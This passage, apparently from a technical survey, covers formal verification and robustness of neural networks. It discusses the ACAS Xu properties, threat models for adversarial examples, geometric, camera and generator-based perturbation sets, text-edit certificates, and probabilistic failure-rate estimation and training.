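In *Reluplex*, Katz, Barrett and colleagues (2017) tested their verifier on a prototype of ACAS Xu, a collision-avoidance system for unmanned aircraft. The system originally used a lookup table of more than 2 gigabytes, which engineers replaced with 45 small networks that need less than 3 megabytes. The previous advice and the time until the aircraft lose vertical separation determine which network runs. Each network takes five inputs: the distance to the other aircraft (the intruder), its direction, its heading and the speeds of both aircraft. It scores five pieces of advice: "clear of conflict" and a weak or strong turn to the left or right. The system chooses the advice with the lowest score, whereas an image classifier chooses the label with the highest.

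One property says that the network must not advise "clear of conflict" when an intruder is straight ahead and approaching. Its input condition is:

- the distance is between 1,500 and 1,800 feet (about 460 to 550 metres);
- the intruder's direction is within 0.06 radians, or 3.4 degrees, of straight ahead;
- its heading differs from that of the aircraft by at least 3.10 radians, which is almost a half-turn;
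- the aircraft flies at 980 feet per second or more, and the intruder at 960 or more.

The output condition is that "clear of conflict" does not have the lowest score. Reluplex proved this for all 42 networks to which the property applied, in about eight hours in total. The proof covers every combination of values in these ranges, whereas a local robustness proof would cover only inputs near one chosen encounter. A pilot can also judge whether the rule makes sense.

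Proving a physically meaningful rule can still give only a weak guarantee. At these speeds the aircraft close at 1,940 feet per second or more, so they are less than a second from meeting. Even a strong turn, at 3 degrees per second, would barely change the aircraft's course in that time. The proof rules out one obvious error, but it does not show that the aircraft will avoid a collision. Katz and colleagues leave proving that to future work.

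Such rules are also easy to get wrong. Another property required that "clear of conflict" never be the worst-scoring advice when the intruder is far away and much slower. Reluplex found violations in 35 of the 36 networks tested. The researchers later decided this behaviour was acceptable, because the networks strongly favour repeating their previous advice. Experts can misstate a rule even for a system with five inputs and a complete reference table, so it is understandable that researchers working on photographs prefer a property they can generate automatically.

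### What standards and regulators ask for

The international standard ISO/IEC 24029-2, published in 2023, sets out how to select, apply and manage formal methods to prove robustness properties of neural networks.

In 2023 the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) and the manufacturer Collins Aerospace published the ForMuLA report on how formal methods could support the approval of machine-learning systems. Its case study is a network that estimates the remaining useful life of an aircraft component from sensor readings. Collins Aerospace also supplied VNN-COMP with a benchmark for this task. According to the company's description in Kaulen and colleagues, checking correctness and robustness is a crucial step in showing that a network has no unintended functions. The benchmark's robustness properties let between 2 and 16 inputs vary by 5% to 40%. Other properties require the estimate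 to move in the right direction when certain readings change, or to stay within an expected range under stated conditions.

Article 15 of the EU's AI Act is much less specific. It requires high-risk AI systems to achieve an appropriate level of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity. Where appropriate, providers must take measures against inputs designed to make a model err, and the article names adversarial examples. It specifies no norm or radius and does not demand a proof, so a certificate could support a provider's case but is not legally required. An amendment that came into force in July 2026 postponed these duties to 2 December 2027 for high-risk uses that the Act lists, such as recruitment, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in products already covered by EU safety law.

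### Is robustness necessary for safety?

Critics object that researchers study local robustness because they can state and check it, rather than because it matters most. Some papers in the field support this. *A Survey of Neural Network Robustness Assessment in Image Recognition* (2024) says researchers prefer local to global robustness because local robustness is easier to specify. *CAMUS* (2019) says they focus on the local property because the global one is intractable. *Generate and Verify* (2020) adds that local robustness gives no information about the kinds of images a network will generally classify correctly.

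Seshia, Desai and colleagues, in *Formal Specification for Deep Neural Networks*, show how much else one could specify. Their survey covers properties such as these:

- monotonicity: for example, a higher income never turns an approved loan application into a refusal, all else being equal;
- semantic invariance: a car detector gives the same answer when the car appears elsewhere in the picture;
- fairness: sensitive attributes such as ethnicity do not influence a decision;
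- temporal properties: a network with memory behaves correctly over a sequence of inputs.

The survey also helps explain why local robustness is easier to check than some of these properties. Because the central input is fixed, a single run on a changed input can reveal a violation. Monotonicity and global robustness compare two runs in which both inputs can vary. To check global robustness, Reluplex had to model two copies of the network over a larger region. As a result, Katz and colleagues could verify local robustness for networks with several hundred nodes, but global robustness only for networks with a few dozen.

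The usual reply to critics is that local robustness is necessary for safety, though not sufficient. Seshia and colleagues agree that it is not sufficient, because some misclassifications matter more than others. Their example is an automatic braking system, which must keep a moving car more than a minimum distance Δ from every obstacle. Engineers can state this requirement exactly.

The same example casts doubt on the claim that robustness is necessary. Suppose that every image in the ball shows the same object, as Huang and colleagues assume. A classifier that changes its label within the ball must then be wrong somewhere, so robustness is necessary for correctness throughout the ball. But the car may still keep a safe distance when an error violates local robustness. If a perturbation turns "van" into "lorry", the car still brakes. If the classifier misses a distant obstacle in one frame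 but detects it in the next, a car travelling at 20 metres per second and processing ten frames per second loses only two metres of stopping distance.

Katz and colleagues note that a network should be robust within a large radius around a point deep inside a class, but that even a tiny radius may be acceptable near a boundary between classes. Around one input in their ACAS Xu tests, Reluplex found a change of advice within a radius of 0.05 and proved that there was none within 0.025. This result alone does not establish whether the network is at fault, because the correct advice may also change nearby. If it does not, the danger depends on whether sensor errors or an attacker can produce inputs that far from the original.

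Robustness in a given ball is necessary for safety only if the correct answer is the same throughout the ball, the inputs in it can occur in practice, and a wrong answer leads to a dangerous action. A malware detector nearly meets these conditions, because attackers choose the files and a single file wrongly labelled harmless can let an infection through. Even there, the relevant changes are edits that keep the malware working, and a norm ball describes those poorly. There are stronger reasons than necessity to start with small balls: the properties can be stated precisely, the tools can be reused, and untested assumptions about attacks have a poor record.

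Seshia and colleagues propose keeping the form of the definition but measuring similarity between scenes instead of between pixels. If two scenes are similar, for instance because a pedestrian stands slightly further to the left in one, the network should give similar outputs for their images. Verifying this requires a mathematical description of scenes and of how a camera turns them into images, and Seshia and colleagues call the existing work on both very preliminary.

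## The view that the allowed changes should follow meaning and threat

Norm balls are a poor model of the edits that keep malware working. *Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research* (Gilmer, Adams and colleagues, 2018) makes a broader criticism of research that presents robustness in a small norm ball as a security improvement. It argues that researchers should start with a threat model of what an attacker wants, knows and can do, and derive the perturbation set from it.

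### What attackers can change

Gilmer and colleagues sort attackers by the inputs they can submit:

- Indistinguishable perturbation: the attacker receives an input and may change it only in ways that a person cannot notice.
- Content-preserving perturbation: the attacker receives an input and may change it visibly, as long as the content survives. Someone who illegally streams a boxing match can crop the picture or film a television screen, because the viewers only want to see the fight.
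- Non-suspicious input: the attacker may submit anything that looks genuine. A person banned from a building can wear any disguise that a guard takes for a real face.
- Content-constrained input: the attacker may submit anything that carries a certain payload. A spammer can write any message that still advertises the product.
- Unconstrained input: the attacker may submit anything at all. A thief who tries to unlock a stolen phone by face recognition has no human observer to worry about.

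Gilmer and colleagues estimate that well over fifty papers used a different set of rules, in which the attacker receives a random test image and may change it by at most ε in some ℓp norm. These rules come closest to the first category, but Gilmer and colleagues looked for a real system whose attackers need an indistinguishable change and found none. For example, someone who wants self-driving cars to miss a stop sign can knock it over, which takes less skill than computing a subtle pattern to stick on it.

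An attacker may not need to change an image at all. If a classifier errs on 5% of ordinary images, a person who submits ordinary images one after another gets an error after 20 attempts on average. Gilmer and colleagues call this the test set attack and point out that many published defences raise the ordinary error rate. A defence that improves robustness in the ball but raises that rate from 5% to 10% reduces the average to 10 attempts.

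They also tried a content-preserving attack on the MNIST network of Mądry and colleagues, which had withstood many attacks within its ℓ∞ radius of 0.3. They left every pixel within two steps of a bright pixel unchanged and let the attacker set the remaining background pixels freely. The digits stayed readable, but the network's robust accuracy was 0%. A cruder attack, which drew a line across the image at a random angle, needed a median of six attempts to cause an error. In this case, thinking of the right set of background changes was harder than specifying it for a verifier, because each background pixel ranges from 0 to 1 and all other pixels are fixed.

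Gilmer and colleagues apply this criticism to security claims and exclude work with other motives, so a norm ball may still be a reasonable model of sensor noise. They concede that norm balls make automatic evaluation possible. They say this kind of evaluation was intended as a toy problem in the 2014 paper that popularised it, and that its solution was supposed to carry over to other problems, but the best solutions did not. Small norm balls are still in use. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) describes a new set of image problems with ℓ∞ radii between 1/255 and 8/255.

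### A shift of one pixel

Gilmer and colleagues also doubt that a norm measures what people notice. They point out that moving an image sideways by one pixel is a subtle change to a person but, for most images, a large change in any ℓp norm.

An image of a handwritten 1 might be a white vertical stroke, 2 pixels wide and 20 pixels tall, on a black background. Black pixels have value 0 and white pixels have value 1. If the stroke moves one pixel to the right, the 20 pixels in its left column turn black and the 20 pixels just beyond its right edge turn white. The ℓ∞ distance between the two images is 1, the largest possible value. The ℓ2 distance is √40, about 6.3, and the ℓ0 count is 40.

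Erasing the stroke instead turns forty white pixels black, so the three distances are again 1, √40 and 40. Under each of these norms, a slightly shifted 1 and a blank image are equally far from the original. A larger ε does not help, because any ball that contains the shifted stroke also contains the blank image, and an ℓ∞ ball of radius 1 contains every valid image. In a photograph, a shift changes smooth areas very little, but one sharp edge between dark and light is enough to bring the ℓ∞ distance close to 1.

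### Patches

Most alternatives to the norm ball describe a change by a few parameters δ, such as an angle or a position. If T_δ(x) is the changed input and Δ is the permitted range of parameters, the perturbation set is {T_δ(x) : δ ∈ Δ}. *Uncovering the Limits of Proof Sharing for Neural Networks* (Das, Ugare and colleagues, 2026) uses this form for geometric changes. But verifiers usually take constraints on pixel values. *Provably Robust Adversarial Examples* (2020) notes that such constraints are easy to write for ℓ∞ changes and patches, but not for geometric changes.

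A patch is a small rectangle in which the attacker controls every pixel, as with a sticker. A 3-by-3 patch fits into a 28-by-28 image at 26 × 26 = 676 positions. For each position, the verifier receives a box in which nine pixels range from 0 to 1 and the others stay fixed. If it proves that the label stays the same throughout all 676 boxes, no 3-by-3 patch can change the label. An attacker who may change any nine pixels has about 3 × 10^20 sets to choose from, too many to check one by one. Verifiers can instead check larger groups of pixels, chosen so that every set of nine lies inside at least one group.

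The patch proof assumes that the attacker changes only one rectangle of limited size. A real sticker covers more pixels as the camera approaches, so the proof applies only beyond a certain distance.

### Rotations

To rotate an image by an angle θ, a program finds out where each pixel of the new image comes from in the old one. For a pixel at offset (u, v) from the centre, the source is at

(u cos θ + v sin θ, −u sin θ + v cos θ).

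At θ = 5°, the pixel at offset (10, 0) comes from (9.96, −0.87), which lies between four pixels of the original. Bilinear interpolation takes a weighted average of the four, and the nearest one, at (10, −1), gets 84% of the weight. As θ grows, this source point moves across the original image, and the pixel's value rises and falls along a curve. The exact set of rotated images is therefore too complicated for a verifier to handle.

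DeepG, a method from 2019, encloses each pixel's curve between two straight lines. Cohen, Ducoffe and colleagues (2026), in *Certified geometric robustness*, break the method into three steps, which we can follow for one pixel between 0° and 1°:

1. Compute the pixel's value at a few angles and fit the highest line that stays below these samples. If the values at 0°, 0.5° and 1° are 0.20, 0.28 and 0.40, one such line is 0.20 + 0.16θ.
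2. Find a bound on how fast the gap between curve and line can change. Suppose it is 0.4 per degree.
3. Lower the line until it lies below the whole curve. Divide the range into ten pieces, each 0.1° wide, and compute the gap at the middle of each. Within a piece the gap can fall below its middle value by at most 0.4 × 0.05 = 0.02. If the smallest middle value is −0.01, the gap never falls below −0.03, so the line 0.17 + 0.16θ is a valid lower bound at every angle.

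An upper line comes from the same procedure. The lines for all pixels go to an ordinary verifier, together with the range of θ.

Sloping lines keep some of the connection between pixels, because the same angle determines every pixel's value. With a fixed range for each pixel, the verifier must also consider images that combine one pixel's value at 0° with its neighbour's value at 1°. Fixed ranges are faster, however, and *Provable Defense Against Geometric Transformations* (2022) uses them, compensating by dividing the range of angles into many small pieces. If the proof succeeds on every piece, it holds for the whole range of angles.

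Cohen and colleagues made DeepG faster by replacing its repeated searches with formulas that a graphics processor can evaluate for all pixels at once. For rotations of up to 30° either way, they proved robustness for 98 of 100 MNIST images; the network misclassified the other two even without rotation. This took 0.4 seconds per image, compared with 211 seconds for the original DeepG on an ordinary processor. They divided the rotation range into 1° pieces, and with 6° pieces they proved robustness for only 86 images. On CIFAR-10, they proved robustness for 65 of 100 images for rotations of up to 10°, while a tool with fixed pixel ranges reached only 23 however finely they divided the angles. On TinyImageNet, which has 200 classes, they proved robustness for only 18 images for rotations of up to 5°, using a network not trained for rotations.

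Bounding each pixel with two straight lines still allows many images that no rotation produces. *Verification of Geometric Robustness of Neural Networks via Piecewise Linear Approximation* (2024) therefore uses several connected line segments for each bound. With pieces of 6°, this method proved 91% of the MNIST images robust instead of 86%, but needed 28 seconds per image. Dividing the angles more finely was faster and more effective. Other changes need different methods. *GSmooth* (2022) certifies blurring and pixelation by taking a vote over randomly changed copies of an image, but its certified accuracy is lower for most kinds of blur and pixelation than for simpler changes.

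A DeepG proof covers every angle in the range, including those nobody sampled. It assumes that a program rotates the stored image about its centre with bilinear interpolation and changes nothing else. Cohen and colleagues, at Airbus and the French aerospace laboratory ONERA, want to verify networks that detect runways during landing. They have so far covered classification and next plan to extend the method to object detection. An aircraft that rolls usually also moves, so the camera records a new view under slightly different light, which the proof does not cover.

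### Camera motion

Moving a camera can reveal surfaces missing from the original image, so a program needs a three-dimensional model of the scene to compute the new one. The MetaRoom benchmark, which Ladner and colleagues describe, uses point clouds (dense sets of measured points) of indoor scenes. A program projects the points onto the image for camera positions within a small range and records the lowest and highest value of each pixel. The verifier then checks whether a network that recognises 20 kinds of object gives the same label to every image whose pixel values stay within those limits.

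The ranges are very small, for example 0.00001 metres along one axis, which is a fraction of the width of a human hair, or 0.00025 degrees around another. The box is probably part of the reason, because it lets 5,376 pixel values vary independently even though a single number controls the camera's motion. The box for even a modest motion would therefore include a huge number of images that no camera could record.

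Robots must cope with much larger movements. *Beyond Binary Success* (2026) tests robot manipulation with the camera displaced by up to 12 centimetres and 12 degrees. *Probabilistic Reachable-Action Verification of Visuomotor Policies via Set-Based Training* (2026) considers a robot camera that can shift by 1 millimetre along each of three axes and turn by 1 degree around each of them. Dividing this range into intervals as small as MetaRoom's would give 100 intervals for each shift and 4,000 for each turn, or about 6 × 10^16 combinations. The paper instead samples camera positions at random and gives a statistical guarantee.

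A MetaRoom proof covers every image in the box. It applies to a real camera only if the point cloud matches the room, the recorded ranges cover every position between the computed views, and the lighting and objects stay the same.

### A generator in front of the classifier

Changes such as fog, wear or different handwriting have no known formula, but a neural network can learn to produce them from enough examples. This network, called a generator G, takes an original image x and a short list of numbers z, called a latent code, and produces a changed image G(x, z). Different codes should give different realistic changes.

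The Marabou team used this idea for a VNN-COMP benchmark on distribution shifts. They trained a generator to apply shear, which slants a digit as italics slant a letter. For a given MNIST image, another network computes the average code μ of its sheared versions. The verifier treats generator and classifier as one large network and tries to prove that

for every z with ‖z − μ‖ ≤ ε, f(G(x, z)) = y,

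where y is the correct label. The verifier needs no new method, since this is a small ball around a point, as in ordinary local robustness. But the ball now lies in the space of codes, where a small step can change hundreds of pixels together.

Another benchmark applies this idea to an aircraft that uses a camera to steer along a taxiway. A generator produces the camera image from the aircraft's distance from the centre line, its heading error and two latent variables between −0.8 and 0.8, which represent changes in the surroundings. The generator and controller together form a network with only four inputs. The verifier checks whether the controller's output stays close to that of a simpler linear model.

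These proofs cover every image that the generator can produce from the permitted codes, so they cover real images only if those codes can produce them. If the generator never learned to draw a wet taxiway, for example, the proof does not cover wet taxiways. It is less dangerous if some codes produce unrealistic images. The verifier may then report a counterexample that could never occur, leaving the engineer without a proof for a classifier that works well.

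### Edits and paraphrases

Characters can't be shifted slightly the way pixel values can, so researchers need a different distance for text. The Levenshtein distance counts the fewest insertions, deletions and substitutions that turn one string into another. A message of 20 characters from a 27-character alphabet has about 1,100 neighbours at distance one and several hundred thousand at distance two. Brau and colleagues report that Abad Rocamora and colleagues have used an extension of this distance to bound how fast a text network's scores can change. With that bound, a single run of the network gives a number of edits within which the label cannot change.

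Such a certificate is suited to defending against spammers who misspell words to get past a filter. It assumes that a few edits preserve the meaning, but one substitution turns "The drug is now safe" into "The drug is not safe", and a medical classifier should distinguish the two. A paraphrase of the first sentence, such as "Nobody should worry about taking this medicine", is many edits away, so a certificate for a few edits does not cover it.

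The safeNLP benchmark tries to cover paraphrases. One of its two datasets contains questions that ask a chatbot whether it is human, and the other contains medical queries. Ladner and colleagues describe how its designers build a specification:

1. Produce variants of a sentence, with changes to characters and words as well as paraphrases from the language model Vicuna.
2. Convert each variant into an embedding, a point with 30 coordinates, by means of the language model Sentence-BERT.
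3. Record the smallest and largest value of each coordinate. These ranges form the smallest box that contains all the variants.
4. Try to prove that a small classifier assigns the correct class to every point in the box.

The classifier has 128 hidden units, two outputs and about 4,200 parameters. Verifiers get 20 seconds for each box. The proof does not cover Sentence-BERT, so it cannot establish where the embedding of a new sentence will lie. If the embedding of a new paraphrase falls outside the box, the classifier may still classify it correctly, but the proof does not guarantee this. The box may also contain points that correspond to no sentence, or to a sentence with a different meaning.

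### Does the set contain the real changes?

Let S be the set of inputs given to a verifier and R the set of changed inputs that occur in practice. The verifier proves that the label is correct throughout S. This guarantees a correct label throughout R only if R lies inside S. The verifier cannot check this because it has no description of R. A norm ball has the same problem whenever real changes exceed ε, but the problem is harder to see when a neural network or language model produced S.

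The condition almost always fails for a generator if we take it literally. The taxiing generator has four inputs, so its images form at most a four-dimensional family in a space with one dimension per pixel. A real photograph almost never matches one of them in every pixel. A weaker, more realistic condition is that every real image lies within a small distance η of some generated image. The verifier must then prove the property for G(x, z) + e, for every permitted code z and every error e with ‖e‖∞ ≤ η. A small norm ball is still useful here because it allows for the generator's errors.

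Engineers can test this condition by collecting real changed images that played no part in training, searching for the code that comes closest to each one, and counting the images that remain more than η away. If 300 randomly collected images all pass, we can be 95% confident that fewer than 1% of images from the same source would fail. (If 1% failed, the chance of finding no failures among 300 would be 0.99^300, about 5%.) A poor search for the code only makes the result more cautious, because engineers would then count some covered images as failures.

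Suppose a sentence box is built from n variants, and a new variant comes from the same source. In any one coordinate, the new value is a new minimum or maximum with a probability of at most 2/(n + 1). With 30 coordinates, the new variant therefore falls outside the box with a probability of at most 60/(n + 1), even if the coordinates are correlated. This bound falls to 1% at 5,999 variants. With only ten variants and independent coordinates, the probability would be 1 − (9/11)^30, or 99.8%. Correlation could lower this figure, but a box around a handful of paraphrases probably misses many others. Adding variants makes the box larger, which makes a proof harder and increases the risk of including sentences from the other class.

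Ladner and colleagues describe the sets of allowed changes in the shear, camera and text benchmarks but report no measurement of how many real changes those sets cover. Progress is clearer in the tools for writing such sets. The second version of VNN-LIB, the competition's specification language, came out in 2026 and can express nonlinear operations and properties of several networks together, though this does not ensure that a specification matches reality. Under the first version, the designers of the taxiing benchmark had to add layers to the network to compare its output with its input. All benchmarks in the main track now have a specification in the new version.

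A random test also gives less assurance against an attacker, who can search for the uncovered 1% and use it every time. Gilmer and colleagues therefore recommend basing the set on attacks seen against a real system. They praise a spam filter by Sculley, Wachman and Brodley, who noticed that spammers deliberately misspelled the words filters looked for. They designed a classifier to withstand those misspellings. The filter could still make errors on other messages, but it addressed an attack common at the time.

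## The view that the failure rate matters more than the worst case

Gilmer and colleagues want to change the set of inputs that a robustness statement covers. Other researchers want to drop the requirement that the statement hold for every input in the set, and instead measure how often a random disturbance changes the label. They object that a classifier fails the worst-case test if there is a single bad input, even one that would never occur by chance.

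### One bad point in a large ball

For the linear classifier on 784 pixels from the first section, changes of 0.01 per pixel shift the score difference by at most 0.784, but typically by only 0.028 if their directions are random. If an image has a margin of 0.2, the classifier is not robust at an ℓ∞ radius of 0.01, but Hoeffding's inequality, a standard bound on sums of random terms, puts the probability of a harmful random shift of at least 0.2 below one in 100 billion. A camera with this noise that took 30 pictures per second would average more than a century between failures.

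*A Statistical Approach to Assessing Neural Network Robustness* (Webb, Rainforth and colleagues, 2018) argues that most applications can accept some risk, so it is enough to show that failures are rarer than a stated threshold. Its example is a network that classifies objects in the path of a self-driving car. The network will almost certainly make some errors, and the manufacturer must still decide whether the car is safe to sell. A verifier that returns one counterexample does not show how common such errors are.

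Guarding against every change can also reduce accuracy. *Probabilistically Robust Learning* (Robey, Chamon and colleagues, 2022) studies two classes of normally distributed data with d features, and changes drawn from an ℓ2 ball. It proves that the extra error shrinks like 1/√d if a linear classifier may fail on a fixed share of the changes, however small, but does not vanish if the classifier must withstand all of them. This is because few points in a high-dimensional ball lie far from the centre in any given direction. In a 784-dimensional ball of radius ε, a random point lies more than about 0.083ε from the centre in a given direction only 1% of the time, so a linear classifier needs only about a twelfth as much margin to withstand 99% of the changes as to withstand them all.

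### Two definitions

A classifier f is probabilistically robust at x, for a distribution D of changes and a tolerance ρ, if

Pr_{δ∼D}( f(x + δ) = f(x) ) ≥ 1 − ρ.

D might be uniform over a norm ball, for example. With ρ = 0.01, the label may differ for one in 100 random perturbations. Even with ρ = 0, the property is slightly weaker than local robustness, because a single point with a different label has probability zero in a continuous ball.

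*PRBench* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2025), which compares training methods on 229 networks, reports both the average probability of a correct label under noise and the share of test images that meet the condition at a given ρ. The two can differ considerably. An ordinary CIFAR-10 network kept the correct label for 97.6% of random changes on average, but about one image in ten had a failure rate above 1%.

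Mangal, Nori and Orso (2019), in *Robustness of Neural Networks*, proposed a definition that is not tied to chosen test images. They draw two inputs x and x′ from the distribution D of real inputs and require

Pr_{x,x′∼D}( ‖F(x′) − F(x)‖ ≤ L · ‖x′ − x‖ | ‖x′ − x‖ ≤ ε ) ≥ 1 − ρ,

where F gives the scores. In words, if two random inputs happen to lie within ε of each other, their scores must almost always be close as well. This is Lipschitz robustness with a random centre and a tolerance for exceptions, so a useful classifier can satisfy it over the whole input space.

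To check the condition, Mangal and colleagues place two copies of the network side by side and work backwards from the violations to a set of input pairs that contains every violating pair. They then sample pairs from this set, discard those more than ε apart, and estimate the total probability of a violation. They report no experiments with this algorithm. The condition is a problem for photographs because two independently taken pictures almost never lie within a small ε of each other. One would need a model of how such close pairs arise, and the result would depend on that model.

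### Counting failures

The simplest way to bound a failure rate is to draw random changes and count the failures. If the true rate is p, the probability of seeing no failure in n independent draws is (1 − p)^n. Setting this to 0.05 and solving for p gives 1 − 0.05^(1/n), which is about 3/n. So after n draws without a failure, we can be 95% confident that the rate is below 3/n. To show a rate below one in a million, we need about three million draws without a failure. If 30 of the three million draws fail, the estimate is ten per million, with a 95% confidence interval from about 7 to 14.

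The bound does not depend on the number of pixels, the size of the network or its design, because the method only runs the network and looks at the label. Levene and Harris (2026), in *Robustness of neural networks to random noise perturbations of their inputs*, likewise treat the network as a black box, and bound its mean squared error under noise with high probability. (Randomized smoothing also relies on random noise, but its guarantee covers every input in the ball, and sampling only adds a small chance that the certificate is wrong.)

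Sampling can still be slow. On a network with about two million parameters, Webb and colleagues needed about an hour for five million draws, so three million would have taken over half an hour for each image. When many images are tested, some will also pass by chance. Among 100 images that each have a true failure rate of exactly one in a million, about five would show no failure in three million draws.

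### Rarer failures

Webb and colleagues reach much lower rates with multi-level splitting, a method that physicists developed around 1950 to estimate how often particles get through a barrier. Let s be the highest score of any other label minus the score of the original label, so that the label can change only when s reaches zero. The method works towards zero in stages:

1. Draw 10,000 random changes and compute s for each.
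2. Find the level that the top 10% exceed, and discard the rest.
3. Copy the survivors until there are 10,000 again, and move each copy by a random walk of 1,000 steps that never falls below the level.
4. Repeat from step 2 until the level reaches zero.

Each round multiplies the probability by 0.1. If six rounds pass and 30% of the samples then have s at or above zero, the estimate is 0.1^6 × 0.3, or three in ten million. Each further zero in the failure rate adds one round, which takes about ten million runs of the network, whereas plain sampling would take ten times as long. If the estimate falls below a preset minimum, the method stops and reports zero.

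Webb and colleagues tested this on 500 properties of a small network that predicts whether two cars will collide. Formal verifiers had already found violations of 172 of the properties. Plain sampling with ten billion draws missed the violations of 8 properties, but splitting found violations of all 172 and none of the other 328. A typical splitting run took 3 seconds, compared with 3 minutes for plain sampling.

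But a reported zero from splitting is weaker evidence than the 3/n bound. The theory behind splitting assumes that the random walks explore each level perfectly, and Webb and colleagues acknowledge that in practice they do not. If the failures lie in a small region and the scores do not rise around it, the walks may all move elsewhere. The 3/n bound comes from plain sampling, which requires no assumption about how the scores vary.

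### Conformal guarantees

Conformal prediction uses random samples to bound the next output. Suppose we draw n random changes and record s for each. The value for one further change is equally likely to take any rank among the n + 1 values, so it exceeds all the recorded ones with probability at most 1/(n + 1). If n is 9,999 and every recorded value is below zero, the next change alters the label with probability at most one in 10,000. This probability averages over all the samples we might have drawn. For 95% confidence given the samples we did draw, the bound is 3/n again.

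For a single label, conformal prediction adds little to counting failures. It is more useful when the output is large, as in a segmentation network, which labels every pixel of an image. We can record the largest difference between any output value and its predicted value, and build a region that contains the whole next output with a stated probability. A program can then check the region against the specification. *Probabilistic Robustness Analysis in High Dimensional Space* (2025) applies probabilistic analysis to segmentation networks.

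The verifier NNV normally computes a set that contains every possible output. *NNV3* (Tumlin, Sasaki and colleagues, 2026) describes an additional conformal mode for problems where this computation is intractable. According to the developers' entry in the report by Ladner and colleagues, this mode scales better to larger networks and inputs but provides only probabilistic guarantees. Kaulen and colleagues report that it was the only NNV method that used a graphics processor in the 2025 competition. If this mode reports that a property holds, a counterexample may still exist, so the answer is not sound in the sense of the first section.

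### Training for a stated tolerance

Robey and colleagues built the tolerance ρ into training. Counting failures gives no useful gradient, so they minimise the conditional value at risk (CVaR), which is the average of the largest fraction ρ of the losses. With ρ = 0.1 and 20 random changes to an image, the network trains on the two changes with the highest loss. On CIFAR-10, at an ℓ∞ radius of 8/255, 88.6% of test images kept the correct label for at least 99% of random changes, compared with 82.3% after adversarial training with PGD. Under a PGD attack, the CVaR-trained network's accuracy was 0.7%, compared with 47.1% for the adversarially trained one.

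Zhang, Wang and colleagues repeated the comparison in 2025 and concluded that adversarial training usually beats methods aimed at reducing the failure rate, even under random noise. They count only images that the network classifies correctly without noise, and criticise Robey and colleagues' code for including the others. The table shows their CIFAR-10 results, in per cent, for noise drawn uniformly from an ℓ∞ ball of radius 0.03. "Stable" means the label stays correct for at least 99% of the changes. The fourth column is the product of the second and third.

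| Training | Correct without noise | Stable, among those | Correct and stable, among all images | Correct under AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 94.9 | 89.8 | 85.2 | 0 |
| Random noise | 94.2 | 94.9 | 89.4 | 0 |
| CVaR | 89.9 | 92.6 | 83.2 | 0 |
| PGD | 83.8 | 98.0 | 82.2 | 46.3 |
| KL-PGD, a variant of PGD | 87.6 | 98.1 | 85.9 | 44.8 |

The ranking depends on which images one counts. PGD training does much better than noise training among correctly classified images, but worse among all images, because it misclassifies more of them to begin with. For a user who wants a correct and stable answer, the relevant column is the fourth, where adding random noise in training does best. The CVaR network did worse here than in Robey and colleagues' own tests, where it classified 93.8% of images correctly without noise, so the training settings probably differed too.

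Under stronger noise, adversarial training scores highest on both measures. At a radius of 0.12, the PGD network kept the correct label for 94.9% of changes on average, the noise-trained network for 70.5% and the ordinary one for 47.1%. Multiplied by accuracy, these figures become 79.5%, 66.4% and 44.6%. Zhang, Wang and colleagues suggest that there may be little practical need for separate methods aimed at the failure rate, but their results support this only for stronger noise.

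They also tested AT-PR, a 2025 method that combines the two approaches. It runs PGD from several starting points, picks the adversarial example surrounded by the largest region of errors, and trains on that one. The network was correct and stable on 84.8% of all images and correct under AutoAttack on 44.0%. Training took more than five times as long as PGD training.

A successor, *Probabilistic Adversarial Training* (Zhang, Zhao and Khastgir, 2026), gives up more worst-case robustness. The method finds adversarial examples by following the gradient with added noise, and gives less weight to those with extreme losses. On CIFAR-10, the network scored 80.6% under noise at scale 0.2, compared with 77.0% after PGD training, but only 32.5% under a PGD attack, compared with 45.8%. Zhang et al. credit part of the gain to the weights, which is hard to reconcile with their formula. An example with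 loss ℓ gets a weight proportional to exp(−βℓ), so at their suggested β of 0.001, the weights for losses of 0 and 10 differ by only 1%. Adding the same weights to PGD training lowered this network's score under noise from 77.0% to 76.0%.

### An opponent does not sample at random

One objection is that an attacker searches for failures instead of waiting for one. In the linear example, a single FGSM step finds a change that random noise would produce less than once in 100 billion attempts. The ordinary network in the table classified no image correctly under AutoAttack, although it kept the correct label for 97.6% of random changes. Webb and colleagues acknowledge that their method may be unsuitable against an "explicit and effective adversary", when the distance to the nearest counterexample may matter more than how common counterexamples are.

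Critics also say that scores based on random sampling are too high to be informative. Casadio and colleagues omitted their scores of 98% to 100% from their detailed discussion because they considered them deceptive. Such scores do look alike, but the differences are easier to see when reported as failure rates. At a radius of 0.03, random changes caused errors in 0.37% of cases after PGD training and in 0.88% after noise training. Webb and colleagues plot failure rates on a logarithmic scale for this reason, and splitting can distinguish a rate of 10^−8 from one of 10^−12. The measure is therefore informative about noise, but even a rate of 10^−12 gives no protection from an attacker who can compute gradients.

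### Which noise?

A failure rate also depends on the distribution D. Zhang, Wang and colleagues tested the same ordinary network at a nominal noise size of 0.1 and measured an average of 61.7% with uniform noise, 44.2% with Gaussian noise and 43.2% with Laplace noise, which produces large values more often.

The differences can be far greater when a disturbance affects many pixels together. Suppose all the weights in the linear example are positive. If dimmer light darkens every pixel by 0.01, the score difference falls by the full 0.784, and the label changes every time. Independent noise of the same size changes the label less than once in 100 billion cases. A natural disturbance can therefore be the worst case, and a test with independent noise would almost certainly miss it.

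Mangal and colleagues reply that testing with a standard distribution still gives useful information when the real one is unknown. The closer the two distributions are, the more information the test gives. If no change is more than c times as likely in reality as in the test, the real failure rate is at most c times the measured bound. But c grows quickly with the number of pixels. If the real density for each of 784 independent pixels can exceed the tested one by 1%, c can reach 1.01^784, or about 2,400. A bound of one in a million then becomes about one in 400. *Non-Parametric Probabilistic Robustness* (2025) proposes a conservative estimate for unknown distributions. Recording the real disturbances and sampling from the recordings is safer where possible.

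### Noise, attackers and both at once

For sensor noise that engineers have measured, the failure rate is the better metric because they can convert it into a frequency and compare it with an acceptable risk. At ten frames per second, a rate of one in a million means one wrong frame every 28 hours of driving, on average. In a fleet of 1,000 cars, it means one every 100 seconds. Whether this is acceptable depends on what a car does after one wrong frame. A worst-case test would reject the network whether or not the rate is acceptable, and would not show how often the network fails.

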